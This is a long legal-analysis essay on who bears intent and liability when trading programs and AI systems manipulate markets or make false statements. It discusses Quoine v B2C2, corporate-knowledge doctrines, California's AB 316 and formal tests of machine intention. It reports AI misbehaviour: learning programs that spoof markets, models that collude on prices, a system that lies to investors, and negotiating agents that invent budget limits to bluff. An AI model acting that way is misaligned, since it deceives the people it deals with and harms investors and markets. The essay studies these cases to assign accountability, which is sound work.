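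Criminal law has stricter requirements for intent. An EU directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. In Britain, prosecutors must prove that a person who created a misleading impression of a market intended to create it, and must also prove a further mental element, such as an intention to make other people trade. An engineer who wanted a profitable program and did not know it was spoofing would have a strong defence.

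Even a civil fine may depend on fault. Germany, for example, fines people for manipulation only if they acted intentionally or with gross carelessness. The ban on misleading signals may also not cover programs that only trade less than they could. In the experiment by Dou and colleagues, the programs' smaller orders were genuine orders to trade every share, and a trader normally has no duty to buy more.

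### Duties to test, monitor and switch off

If nobody intended the manipulation, regulators can ask whether the firm controlled its software properly. EU rules require trading firms to test an algorithm before using or substantially changing it, monitor its orders in real time and look for signs of manipulation. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders in an emergency. Britain has similar rules. A firm can break the law by failing to monitor its program, even if the program never manipulates the market.

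American rules are less uniform. The SEC requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to maintain controls over the orders they send. For futures markets, the CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead. Firms registered with the CFTC must still supervise their business diligently, whatever software they use.

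The SEC's 2013 case against Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows how these duties apply without intent. Engineers had left old code on one of the company's servers, and a software update reactivated it on August 1, 2012. Before trading opened that day, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The system then sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's claims that its controls were inadequate. Its software had malfunctioned, not learned to manipulate, but the SEC could use the same rule against a broker that failed to control a learning program.

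A learning program is harder to test than ordinary software. Firms often test a strategy on records of past trading, but the traders in those records cannot react to a new order. Spoofing was profitable for Byrd's program only because other traders responded to its bids, so a test on past data could easily miss the problem. Byrd recommends simulations in which other traders can react, and suggests that regulators could require firms to use several detectors. If a program keeps learning after its release, its behaviour may change substantially without anybody updating the code, so the firm has to decide when to test it again.

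Regulators have begun to warn about these risks. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI whether they build it or buy it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It added that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, said in December 2025 that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to harm investors or markets.

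### Would a rule based on harm be better?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) argues that the EU's rules have significant gaps despite their focus on signals. Azzutti proposes a clearer definition of manipulation, centred on harm, and stronger administrative and criminal liability. Supervisors would focus on how programs behave, and would share technology across the EU to detect manipulation that spans several markets. Firms would face stricter requirements for riskier AI systems throughout development and use, modelled on the EU AI Act.

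The main objection to a rule based on effects is that it could catch legitimate market makers. Suppose a market maker wants to buy 1,000 shares and bids for all 1,000 on each of five exchanges, planning to cancel the other four bids as soon as one trades. Other traders see demand for 5,000 shares, and the price may rise. The market maker has overstated its demand, but only to find a seller quickly. EU law has a defence for orders placed for a legitimate reason, but only if they also follow a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few. The market maker's protection therefore depends largely on whether a regulator considers the signal from its bids misleading.

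Focusing on harm might help, because a regulator could leave the market maker alone if nobody lost money through its extra bids. But harm can be hard to measure. Spoofing in Byrd's simulation hurt the fast traders and slightly helped everyone else, because the fast traders had been profiting at the others' expense. In the benchmark simulation, many of the losses could fall on people who were not trading in the market. A regulator that counted only the average trader's losses might clear both programs.

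## Whose state of mind can stand in for the program's?

A court can usually treat what a program did as the act of the firm that used it. It is harder to find a person whose knowledge or purpose can be matched to that act. If the program follows fixed instructions, the natural choice is the programmer. If it learned the harmful behaviour, the best choice is probably whoever noticed the behaviour and left the program running. If nobody noticed, there is usually no guilty mind that the rules for employees, agents and companies could attribute to the firm.

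### Four candidates

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives an example in *AI and the Law* (2025). A company lets an AI system write all its messages to investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign up if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, making a false statement to persuade somebody to invest is a crime only if the speaker knows it is false or is reckless about its truth.

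Suppose also that the company bought the system from a developer, and that a sales assistant uses it every day. A prosecutor can then look for a guilty mind in four places.

| Candidate | What they probably know | How a court could connect them to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | How the system learns, but not what it will tell a particular investor | The program carried out the programmer's plan |
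| Developer | Test results and complaints from other customers | The developer helped the deployer, and its employees' knowledge counts as its own |
| Deployer | What the system is for, and what investors complain about | The system writes on the company's behalf, and its employees' knowledge counts as its own |
| User | The request they typed, and the reply if they read it | They asked for the statement or passed it on |

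The Law Commission thinks a case against the company could fail because the company knew the system was sending messages but did not know about any particular message. If the prosecutor alleged recklessness instead, the company could answer that careful development and testing had made the risk of false statements look small. That answer is less convincing when the system is a language model. The Commission's paper warns lawyers that AI systems are well known to invent legal cases, so a company that let one write to investors unchecked would struggle to say it was unaware of the danger.

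### What the programmer knew in Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is probably the fullest judicial discussion of whose knowledge counts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin, and the order book thinned out over the next six days. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the Ethereum they had borrowed, so it automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

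The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum in case there were too few orders. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange took about 3,092 Bitcoin from their accounts, more than they held, in return for 309 Ethereum that would normally have cost about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

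Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, as in England, one side's mistake matters only if the other side had some awareness of it. The contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

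Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, looked at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote it, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. It also took into account anything he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover a mistake and leave its software running to exploit it.

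On this test, Boonen had done nothing wrong. He added the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. This weakened Quoine's case regardless of what Boonen knew.

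### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances. Such a trader would clearly have thought something had gone wrong, because Boonen himself emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Under the majority's test, Quoine had to show that Boonen foresaw the breakdown or believed that any trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought it artificial to judge a contract by what somebody had in mind months before it existed.

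The majority thought it was more artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades. It reasoned that both sides had chosen to deal through software, knowing that nobody would check the price before a trade went through. That is a fair point about ordinary bad bargains, but it is hard to believe the customers had accepted the risk that somebody else's failure to update a program would make them pay 250 times the market rate. Mance's solution would have cost B2C2 only a windfall. He would also have let a court refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the Bitcoin.

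Mance's test is much less suitable for fraud or spoofing. It treats a person as knowing what they would have known had they been watching, which is reasonable when the only consequence is returning a windfall. It would be hard to justify convicting Boonen of a crime based on what he would have realised had he been awake. The majority's test suits those cases better, and it fits the conviction of Michael Coscia, who chose in advance the conditions under which his software would cancel its orders.

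### What if the program had learned the price?

The majority described a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and also as one that does just what its programmer told it to do. Both descriptions fit Boonen's software. But a trained neural network can also give the same output every time, even though nobody chose that output. The programmer's mind matters because the programmer chose the response, so a court should not apply the rule to a trained model merely because its behaviour is repeatable.

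Suppose Boonen had not written a fallback price, and his program had instead kept learning after he finished it. Over several months, it found that absurdly expensive offers occasionally sold when the order book was nearly empty. Boonen could not have had a view about the 10-Bitcoin offer when he wrote the learning rule, because the offer did not exist yet. He knew the program would look for profitable trades and that some of them come from other people's mistakes, but that is true of almost any trading program.

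The majority's rule could still apply in some cases. Menon wrote that programmers "are not expected to be prophets"; it is enough that they contemplated a type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. That would cover a programmer who rewarded the program for finding other traders' errors, but probably not one who rewarded it for profit. Kingsley Napley, a law firm discussing the trial ruling, thought the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

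The part of the rule about later knowledge works better for a learning program. If Boonen had noticed in March that the program was selling Ethereum at 200 times the market rate, and had left it running to profit from more mistakes, a court could use what he knew then. The same would apply to a colleague who ran the program but had not written any of it. A court would then likely focus on someone at the deployer and what they saw in the program's results.

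Unfortunately, this rewards a firm for not checking. The Singapore court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so a manager who suspects a problem and avoids checking counts as knowing about it. But a manager who never suspected anything is not wilfully blind, even if a careful manager would have checked.

### Employers, agents and innocent agents

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. American lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, and English lawyers call it vicarious liability. If a salesman knowingly lies to an investor, the company is liable for his deceit. The court does not have to ask what his managers knew, because the salesman both made the statement and knew it was false.

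The investor-relations system can supply the statement but not the state of mind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on civil liability for AI. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the taskforce thinks a company generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool has no legal personality and so cannot be liable itself. The company can still be liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. For deceit, the taskforce would look for a developer or user who intended the false output or was reckless about it, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The legal statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they have often cited the taskforce's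 earlier ones.

Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, propose a statute that would make firms vicariously liable for AI. They argue that victims should not lose their rights when a firm replaces its staff with software. The proposal works well for carelessness, because a court could compare the program's conduct with a competent employee's. It works less well for deceit, because the statute would have to define a lie by a program or allow the claim without a lie.

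Employer liability also depends on whether the employee was doing their job or pursuing a private purpose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, points out that programs rarely have private purposes, so it would be more natural to treat everything they do as part of the job. The firm would then be liable for every malfunction, a broader liability than it has for a human employee.

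Agency law has a similar limit. An agent agrees to act for a principal, who keeps a right of control. The principal has to honour deals the agent was authorised to make, and courts often treat the principal as knowing what the agent knew. Software cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' manuscripts, and concludes that the author's agent is the agency, not its software. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. That is enough to make a company responsible for its program's words, but the program has no knowledge that a court could attribute to the company.

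The innocent-agent doctrine in criminal law is the closest fit, because the person who carries out the act does not need a guilty mind. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need it, but a five-year-old child found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction because she had planned the death, and the innocence of the nurse and child did not excuse her. The *Model Penal Code* similarly makes people liable for causing an "innocent or irresponsible person" to commit an offence if they have the state of mind the offence requires.

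A program is not a person, but a court hardly needs the innocent-agent doctrine for software when it can call the program a tool. Either way, someone who tells a chatbot to write a fraudulent prospectus is guilty of the fraud. But someone must have had the plan. Employer liability requires a guilty employee, and the innocent-agent doctrine requires a guilty person directing the agent, while the company in the Law Commission's example may have neither.

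### How a company comes to know something

A company's state of mind has to come from people, and American and British criminal law differ on which people count. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit (*New York Central Railroad v. United States*, 1909). British courts traditionally looked only at the most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then charged a customer the full price. The House of Lords held that the store manager who should have prevented this was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own.

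Parliament has since made companies easier to convict. Under a 2023 statute, a company commits fraud or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A separate offence covers large organisations that fail to prevent fraud by employees and other associates, unless they had reasonable procedures. But both rules require someone to have committed the underlying crime. The Law Commission notes that this complicates cases where the wrongdoing came from an AI system.

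The knowledge may also be spread across several employees. Suppose an engineer at the investment company knows the system sells more when it exaggerates, a product manager knows the true returns, and a sales assistant has read what the system told one investor. Each may believe that everything is fine, even though together they know enough to realise that the company is misleading people.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals. The court reasoned that companies divide up their work, so the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. But prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and they had evidence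 that it was indifferent to its reporting duties.

Other courts have refused to combine knowledge in this way. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a case about false claims for government money. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an English owner knew that his bungalow had serious structural problems, and his estate agent, who did not know, recommended it to the buyers. The buyers lost their claim for deceit because the agent believed what he said and the owner did not know he was saying it, so nobody had been dishonest.

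The objection to combining employees' knowledge is strongest for fraud. If two honest employees each know part of the truth, adding their knowledge together doesn't show that anyone decided to deceive. Combining knowledge makes more sense for a duty to report, since that duty exists to make a company bring its information together. It makes no sense for purpose, because a purpose can't be assembled from parts held by different employees.

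American courts sometimes infer that a guilty employee exists without identifying one. In a 2008 securities case, *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs*, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that somebody senior must have approved such a dramatic statement and known it was false. Automation weakens this inference. If an AI system writes a company's announcements and nobody reviews them, the company may publish even an outrageous falsehood without anyone there knowing about it.

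### Making algorithms part of the company's mind

Law professor Mihailis Diamantis warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they hand decisions over to algorithms. His paper *The Extended Corporate Mind* proposes treating those algorithms as part of the company's mind. He borrows the idea from philosophers who argue that a mind can include things outside the brain. In an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with memory loss writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

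On this view, the algorithms a company relies on to make decisions are like the notebook. If the investor-relations system stores the true returns on an investment but sends investors different figures, a court could find that the company knew the truth, even if no employee had seen both sets of figures. The court would not have to treat the program as a separate being with its own intentions.

The proposal is persuasive for facts that a company constantly uses, but companies store much more information that they never look at. If all of it counted as knowledge, a large company would know almost everything, including facts in millions of old emails. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge, based on how efficiently and reliably a company's systems can retrieve information. That would give an auditor something to test. But a judge would still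 have to decide how easy retrieval must be, and a fact that a company could have found in a second may have played no part in the statement it made.

Purpose is harder to establish by treating the system as part of the company's mind. The system may have learned to make false statements because the company rewarded it for sales, which is lawful. In that case, this approach does not settle whether the company aimed to deceive investors or only to sell to them.

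*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) suggests a simpler test. A company that has substantial control over an algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it should be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. The company could then not escape liability by pointing out that no employee was involved. But a human employee who repeats a false figure in good faith does not commit fraud, so a court would still have to decide whether the algorithm was more like an honest employee or a dishonest one.

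### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence cannot defend a claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban would defeat an argument like Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate than "a simple but powerful guardrail", the description given by the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

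AB 316 does not create a new claim, remove any element of an existing one, or supply a missing state of mind. Suppose a misled investor sues the company for fraud in California. She still has to prove that:

- the company made a false statement to her;
- it knew the statement was false, or made it recklessly;
- it intended her to rely on the statement;
- she reasonably did so and lost money as a result.

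The company cannot escape responsibility by saying that its AI decided to lie, but it can still argue that nobody at the company knew, since that disputes the second element without blaming the AI. The investor might do better with a negligence claim. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, perhaps because it never tested the system, and that this carelessness caused her loss.

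Defendants can still argue that somebody else was partly to blame, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. They also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer could still say that nobody could have predicted what its program would learn. That comes close to the banned argument, and judges will have to separate the two. They could ask whether the defence depends on the risk having been unforeseeable. A company might have a real answer to negligence if it had tested the system thoroughly and found nothing, but it could not rely on the system's independence if it had seen the system exaggerate in tests.

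### When several firms control one system

The developer, the deployer and the user are often separate, and there may be other firms between them. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a typical chain in which one firm trains the model, another hosts it and adds standing instructions, a third builds an application around it, and the user types a request. Any of them can affect the answer. The Law Commission adds the firms that collect and prepare the training data. These firms may greatly influence a system without ever seeing how anyone uses it.

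Knowledge is also split among the developer, the deployer and the host. Suppose the developer's tests show that its model exaggerates when customers reward it for sales, but the developer does not know that anyone uses it to sell investments. The deployer knows what it uses the model for but has never seen the tests. The host only keeps the service running. Together they know enough for fraud, but none of them knows enough alone. If courts hesitate to combine the knowledge of employees in one company, they should hesitate more when the people work for different companies that are not acting together.

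This changes if one company passes its information to the other. If the developer sends its test results to the deployer, and the deployer still lets the system write to investors unchecked, the deployer looks reckless. If the deployer reports false statements and the developer keeps supplying the model, the developer knows about the problem, but an accomplice usually has to intend to help, as the prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar showed. Warnings, incident reports and usage logs could therefore decide who is liable, and a firm might respond by keeping fewer of them. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers facing liability could discard logs or split a system between countries.

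Liability is easier to divide when a claim does not depend on knowledge. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot pass its duty to patients on to a supplier, so it has to compensate an injured patient, but it can ask a court to make the developer contribute. In another example, two waste plants carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river, one using only human staff and the other an AI system. Together they push the pollution above a harmful threshold. A court might hold both liable for contributing to the damage, even if neither plant's waste would have caused it alone.

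Control matters in defamation too. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the taskforce's view that a model's developer could count as the publisher of a false statement if it had enough practical ability to stop further publication. This could apply even to a developer that only licensed its model to another firm, which might otherwise seem too remote from the statement to be its publisher. A victim therefore has a reason to complain to the developer as well as to the company whose chatbot made the statement.

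In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate, and they would use strict or no-fault compensation schemes instead of trying to identify a cause. Their argument is strongest when a court has to decide which firm's choices produced a harmful answer. It is weaker when the claim depends on knowledge, because a court can ask what each person knew and did next without determining how much each contributed to the output.

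## Could a program's own behaviour count as intent?

A program's behaviour can be good evidence of why it placed an order or set a price, and computer scientists have a fairly precise test for this. The test works poorly on software that acts out of habit, and a program's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drove its decisions. A court could also treat a program's behaviour as intentional for a limited purpose, such as deciding whether a company must pay for a misleading order, without deciding that the program has a mind. No court seems to have done this yet for fraud, spoofing or price fixing.

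### Intent without a mind

Somebody who asks whether a program can intend something may be asking whether it has beliefs and desires, as a person does, or whether the law can treat what it did as intentional. A court can treat a program's behaviour as intentional without taking a view on whether the program has a mind.

When an online shop accepts an order at three in the morning, no employee intends that particular sale. US statutes on electronic commerce still make the contract binding, because the shop chose to sell through its website. Gervais and Nay build on examples like this in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article that divides the problem into three layers: status (who is a legal person, with rights and duties), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility for particular conduct), and governance (practical arrangements such as regulation, insurance and compensation).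 They argue that courts can settle attribution without deciding who is a legal person.

Gervais and Nay argue that treating a program's behaviour as intent would not, in effect, make the program a legal person. A legal person is generally a person for every purpose, whereas attribution can vary between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. The company also still pays, and the program gains no right to sue or own property. The law on animals supports their argument, because a keeper can be liable for what a dog does without a court asking whether the dog had a guilty mind.

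Their claim that existing law already provides the tools is less convincing. The online sale is binding because contract law uses an objective test. But fraud requires a guilty state of mind, and the usual rules for employees and agents cannot supply one if only a program was involved, so a court that counted the program's conduct as fraudulent intent would be changing the law.

### A test from computer science

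Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a test that applies to software. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if something else were certain to destroy it.

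More formally, an agent that chose action A over an alternative B intended an outcome if:

expected payoff of A ≤ expected payoff of B with the outcome guaranteed

The outcome can have several parts, but each must be necessary to make B as good as A. Otherwise, Alice's car would count as intended whenever somebody listed it alongside the insurance money.

Suppose a spoofing program has 1,000 shares to sell, and the highest bid is $10.00. The program bids for 20,000 shares at $9.99. Other traders see the demand and raise their own bids to $10.05. The program sells its 1,000 shares at that price, which earns an extra $50, and cancels the large bid. After $10 in exchange fees, it is $40 better off than if it had just sold at $10.00.

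A market-making program places the same bid, but it has no shares to sell. Its strategy is to buy 20,000 shares and resell them for a cent more, which would earn $200. It finds a seller only half the time, so it earns $100 on average, or $90 after fees. It cancels the bid if the wider market suddenly falls, because the shares would then be worth less than $9.99.

| What happens | Spoofing program gains | Market-making program gains |
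|---|---|---|
| It places the bid | $40 | $90 |
| It does not place the bid | $0 | $0 |
| It does not place the bid, but the price rises to $10.05 anyway | $50 | $0 |
| It does not place the bid, but gets the same purchases anyway | $0 | $100 |

The spoofing program would skip the bid if the price were going to rise anyway, because $50 is more than $40. It therefore placed the bid to raise the price. The market-making program would gain nothing from a higher price and would skip the bid only if it could buy the same shares another way, so it placed the bid to buy shares.

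In the United States, however, spoofing depends on an intent to cancel, and both programs cancel. The relevant alternative is to leave the bid in place. The spoofing program always cancels to avoid buying the 20,000 shares, and it would have no need to cancel if the bid were certain not to trade. The market-making program cancels only to avoid buying after a fall. Ward and colleagues allow an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A court needs that flexibility here, because the spoofing program intends to avoid a trade at all times, while the market-making program intends to do so only when the market has dropped. The Seventh Circuit made much the same distinction between Michael Coscia's large orders and ordinary stop-loss orders.

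### Where the test gives awkward answers

Suppose the market-making program also has 1,000 shares to sell. The bid now earns it $140, made up of $100 from trading and $50 from the higher price, less $10 in fees. If the purchases and the price rise were both guaranteed without the bid, the program would make $150, which is more than $140, so the test counts both as intended. But the program would have placed the bid for the purchases alone. Ward and colleagues designed the test to handle cases like a donor who gives to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. In a financial market, the test could make an honest trader look like a manipulator whenever a price move happened to benefit them.

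The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of Halpern's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, a prosecutor could compare the 20,000-share bid with no bid to ask why the program bid at all, or with a 1,000-share bid to ask why the bid was so large.

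The test corresponds to purpose rather than knowledge. When the spoofing program sells at $10.05, the buyer overpays, but the program gains nothing from the buyer's loss as such, so the test treats the loss as a side effect. The law often treats such a loss as intended. Under the Restatement, a human trader who was substantially certain of the loss would have intended it.

Ward and colleagues summarise Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of algorithmic intent, which would cover such side effects. In his example, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends murder. Ashton also holds that an agent can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens, and that an agent that intends a result also intends the steps it needs to get there. Without the rule about necessary steps, a firm accused of spoofing could say that its program intended only to make a profit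 and that raising the price was just a step towards it.

### Running the test on a real program

An investigator often doesn't know what a program values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition of intent that relies only on behaviour. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the program then acts differently. This version provably agrees with the original if the program always adapts optimally to its circumstances and changes its behaviour only to do better.

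In one test, researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas at the start, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. The apple trial was a control, and it suggests that the model was not reacting to just any change in the wording.

Another trial probably gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. A more natural explanation is that naming the explosive alerted the model to what it was translating. Ward and colleagues also suggest that the new wording may have changed how the model balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

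Learned habits are a bigger problem. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. The test shows that the agent was not trying to get the coin, although its training had rewarded it for doing so.

The same test might miss a seemingly obvious purpose in Byrd's trading program, which learned on its own to spoof in a simulated market. The program chose its actions using scores it had built up in training. If an investigator made the price rise without a large bid, the program might still bid because bids had always worked before. The investigator would then find no intent to raise the price, even though the program had learned to bid because bids raised the price. The investigator could let the program keep learning and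 see whether it stopped bidding, but the extra learning would somewhat change the program being tested.

### From intention to deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), an earlier paper by Ward and three colleagues, defines deception similarly. An agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not itself believe. This is close to English law's test for deceit.

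In the trading example, the other traders falsely believe that somebody wants to buy 20,000 shares. If they had already believed this, they would have raised their prices without the large bid, and the spoofing program would have had no reason to place it. On this reasoning, the program intended the false belief as a means of raising the price.

The main difficulty is deciding what software believes. The paper again defines this by behaviour, so an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true. A fast trading program that adds up the bids and raises its price would count as having a belief, though it may have no concept of a buyer. The spoofing program may have learned only that prices tend to rise after large bids. It would then have intended the price rise, but it is a stretch to say it intended anybody to believe something false.

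Most of the false statements that chatbots invent would probably not qualify as deception either. When ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl that Mark Walters had embezzled money, nothing suggested that the answer's function was to make Riehl believe it. The investment system in the Law Commission's example is a more plausible case of deception. If it exaggerated to hesitant investors but was accurate with those who had already decided to buy, the exaggerations would look like a way of winning sales.

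### Five factors instead of a test

Gervais and Nay do not use a formal test. They would have courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat a program's conduct as intentional:

- whether it chose its own methods without human control;
- whether it kept pursuing the same goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- whether its behaviour is too opaque for even its designers to explain;
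- whether the firm used it in a high-risk setting, such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay report two experiments on how AI agents behave. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web service despite deliberate faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, although Gervais and Nay don't say how often. Claude Code, a programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human direction.

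The negotiations are useful evidence that a company should expect such an agent to bluff if it lets the agent negotiate. The web-service trials are weaker evidence of intent. They show that the agent stuck to a goal people had given it, but in the hardest legal cases the goal is lawful and the program finds an unlawful way to reach it.

The factors also would not distinguish the spoofing program from the market-making program. Both choose their own orders, persist in seeking profit, operate in finance and may be hard to explain, and other traders rely on the bids of both. Opacity and a high-risk setting are reasons to make companies easier to sue, but they have little to do with what a program was trying to achieve. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish intent in any deeper sense. The factors may be enough for compensating victims, but a spoofing case depends on the purpose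 of particular orders, so the formal test is more useful there.

They would not extend machine intent to criminal guilt, because a program cannot be meaningfully blamed or punished. Prosecutors would instead look for people who recklessly deployed a dangerous system.

### Tracing a program's conduct back to people

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses a program's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and used it. The paper calls this a "permeable" legal fiction, meaning that a court looks through the program to the human choices behind it. Three features of the program serve as proxies for three elements of fault.

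| Feature of the program | Element of fault | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The reward function and training data |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Logged warnings and risk scores |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Filters, safety tests and human approval steps |

The court then draws a graph with a node for each person, company and program, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. It weights each arrow as light, moderate or heavy. In the paper's main example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other programs that copy copyrighted material. The developer's arrow is heavy if it rewarded CreatorBot mainly for collecting data quickly, ignored logged warnings about copyright and relied on a crude list of blocked sites. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy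 if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

The graph is a good way to organise evidence when several firms are involved, but its weights are judgements, so two experts could weight it differently. It can also draw attention to the wrong relationship. In analysing the RealPage litigation, Mukherjee and Chang give a heavy weight to the arrow from RealPage to its software, and look for the agreement in the landlords' decision to hand over their pricing. A strong link between the vendor and its software does not show that the landlords agreed with one another.

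The reward function is also an imperfect guide to intent, since the CoinRun agent learned to pursue something other than what its designers had rewarded. If a program learned to spoof on its own, logged warnings and missing safeguards could help prove recklessness or negligence, but not the intent that spoofing requires.

Mukherjee and Chang probably go too far when they suggest that a developer cannot claim ignorance of a risk if its model's training data described that risk. Large language models learn from much of the public internet, so under this rule their developers would count as knowing about almost every documented danger. A logged warning about a particular action is much better evidence of knowledge, especially if somebody read it.

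### Does written reasoning reveal collusion?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator might hope to find evidence of collusion there. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this in the kind of simulated market that earlier pricing experiments used. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in a market with two sellers, and eight of them repeated the task with three sellers. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another added that a lower price might increase sales.

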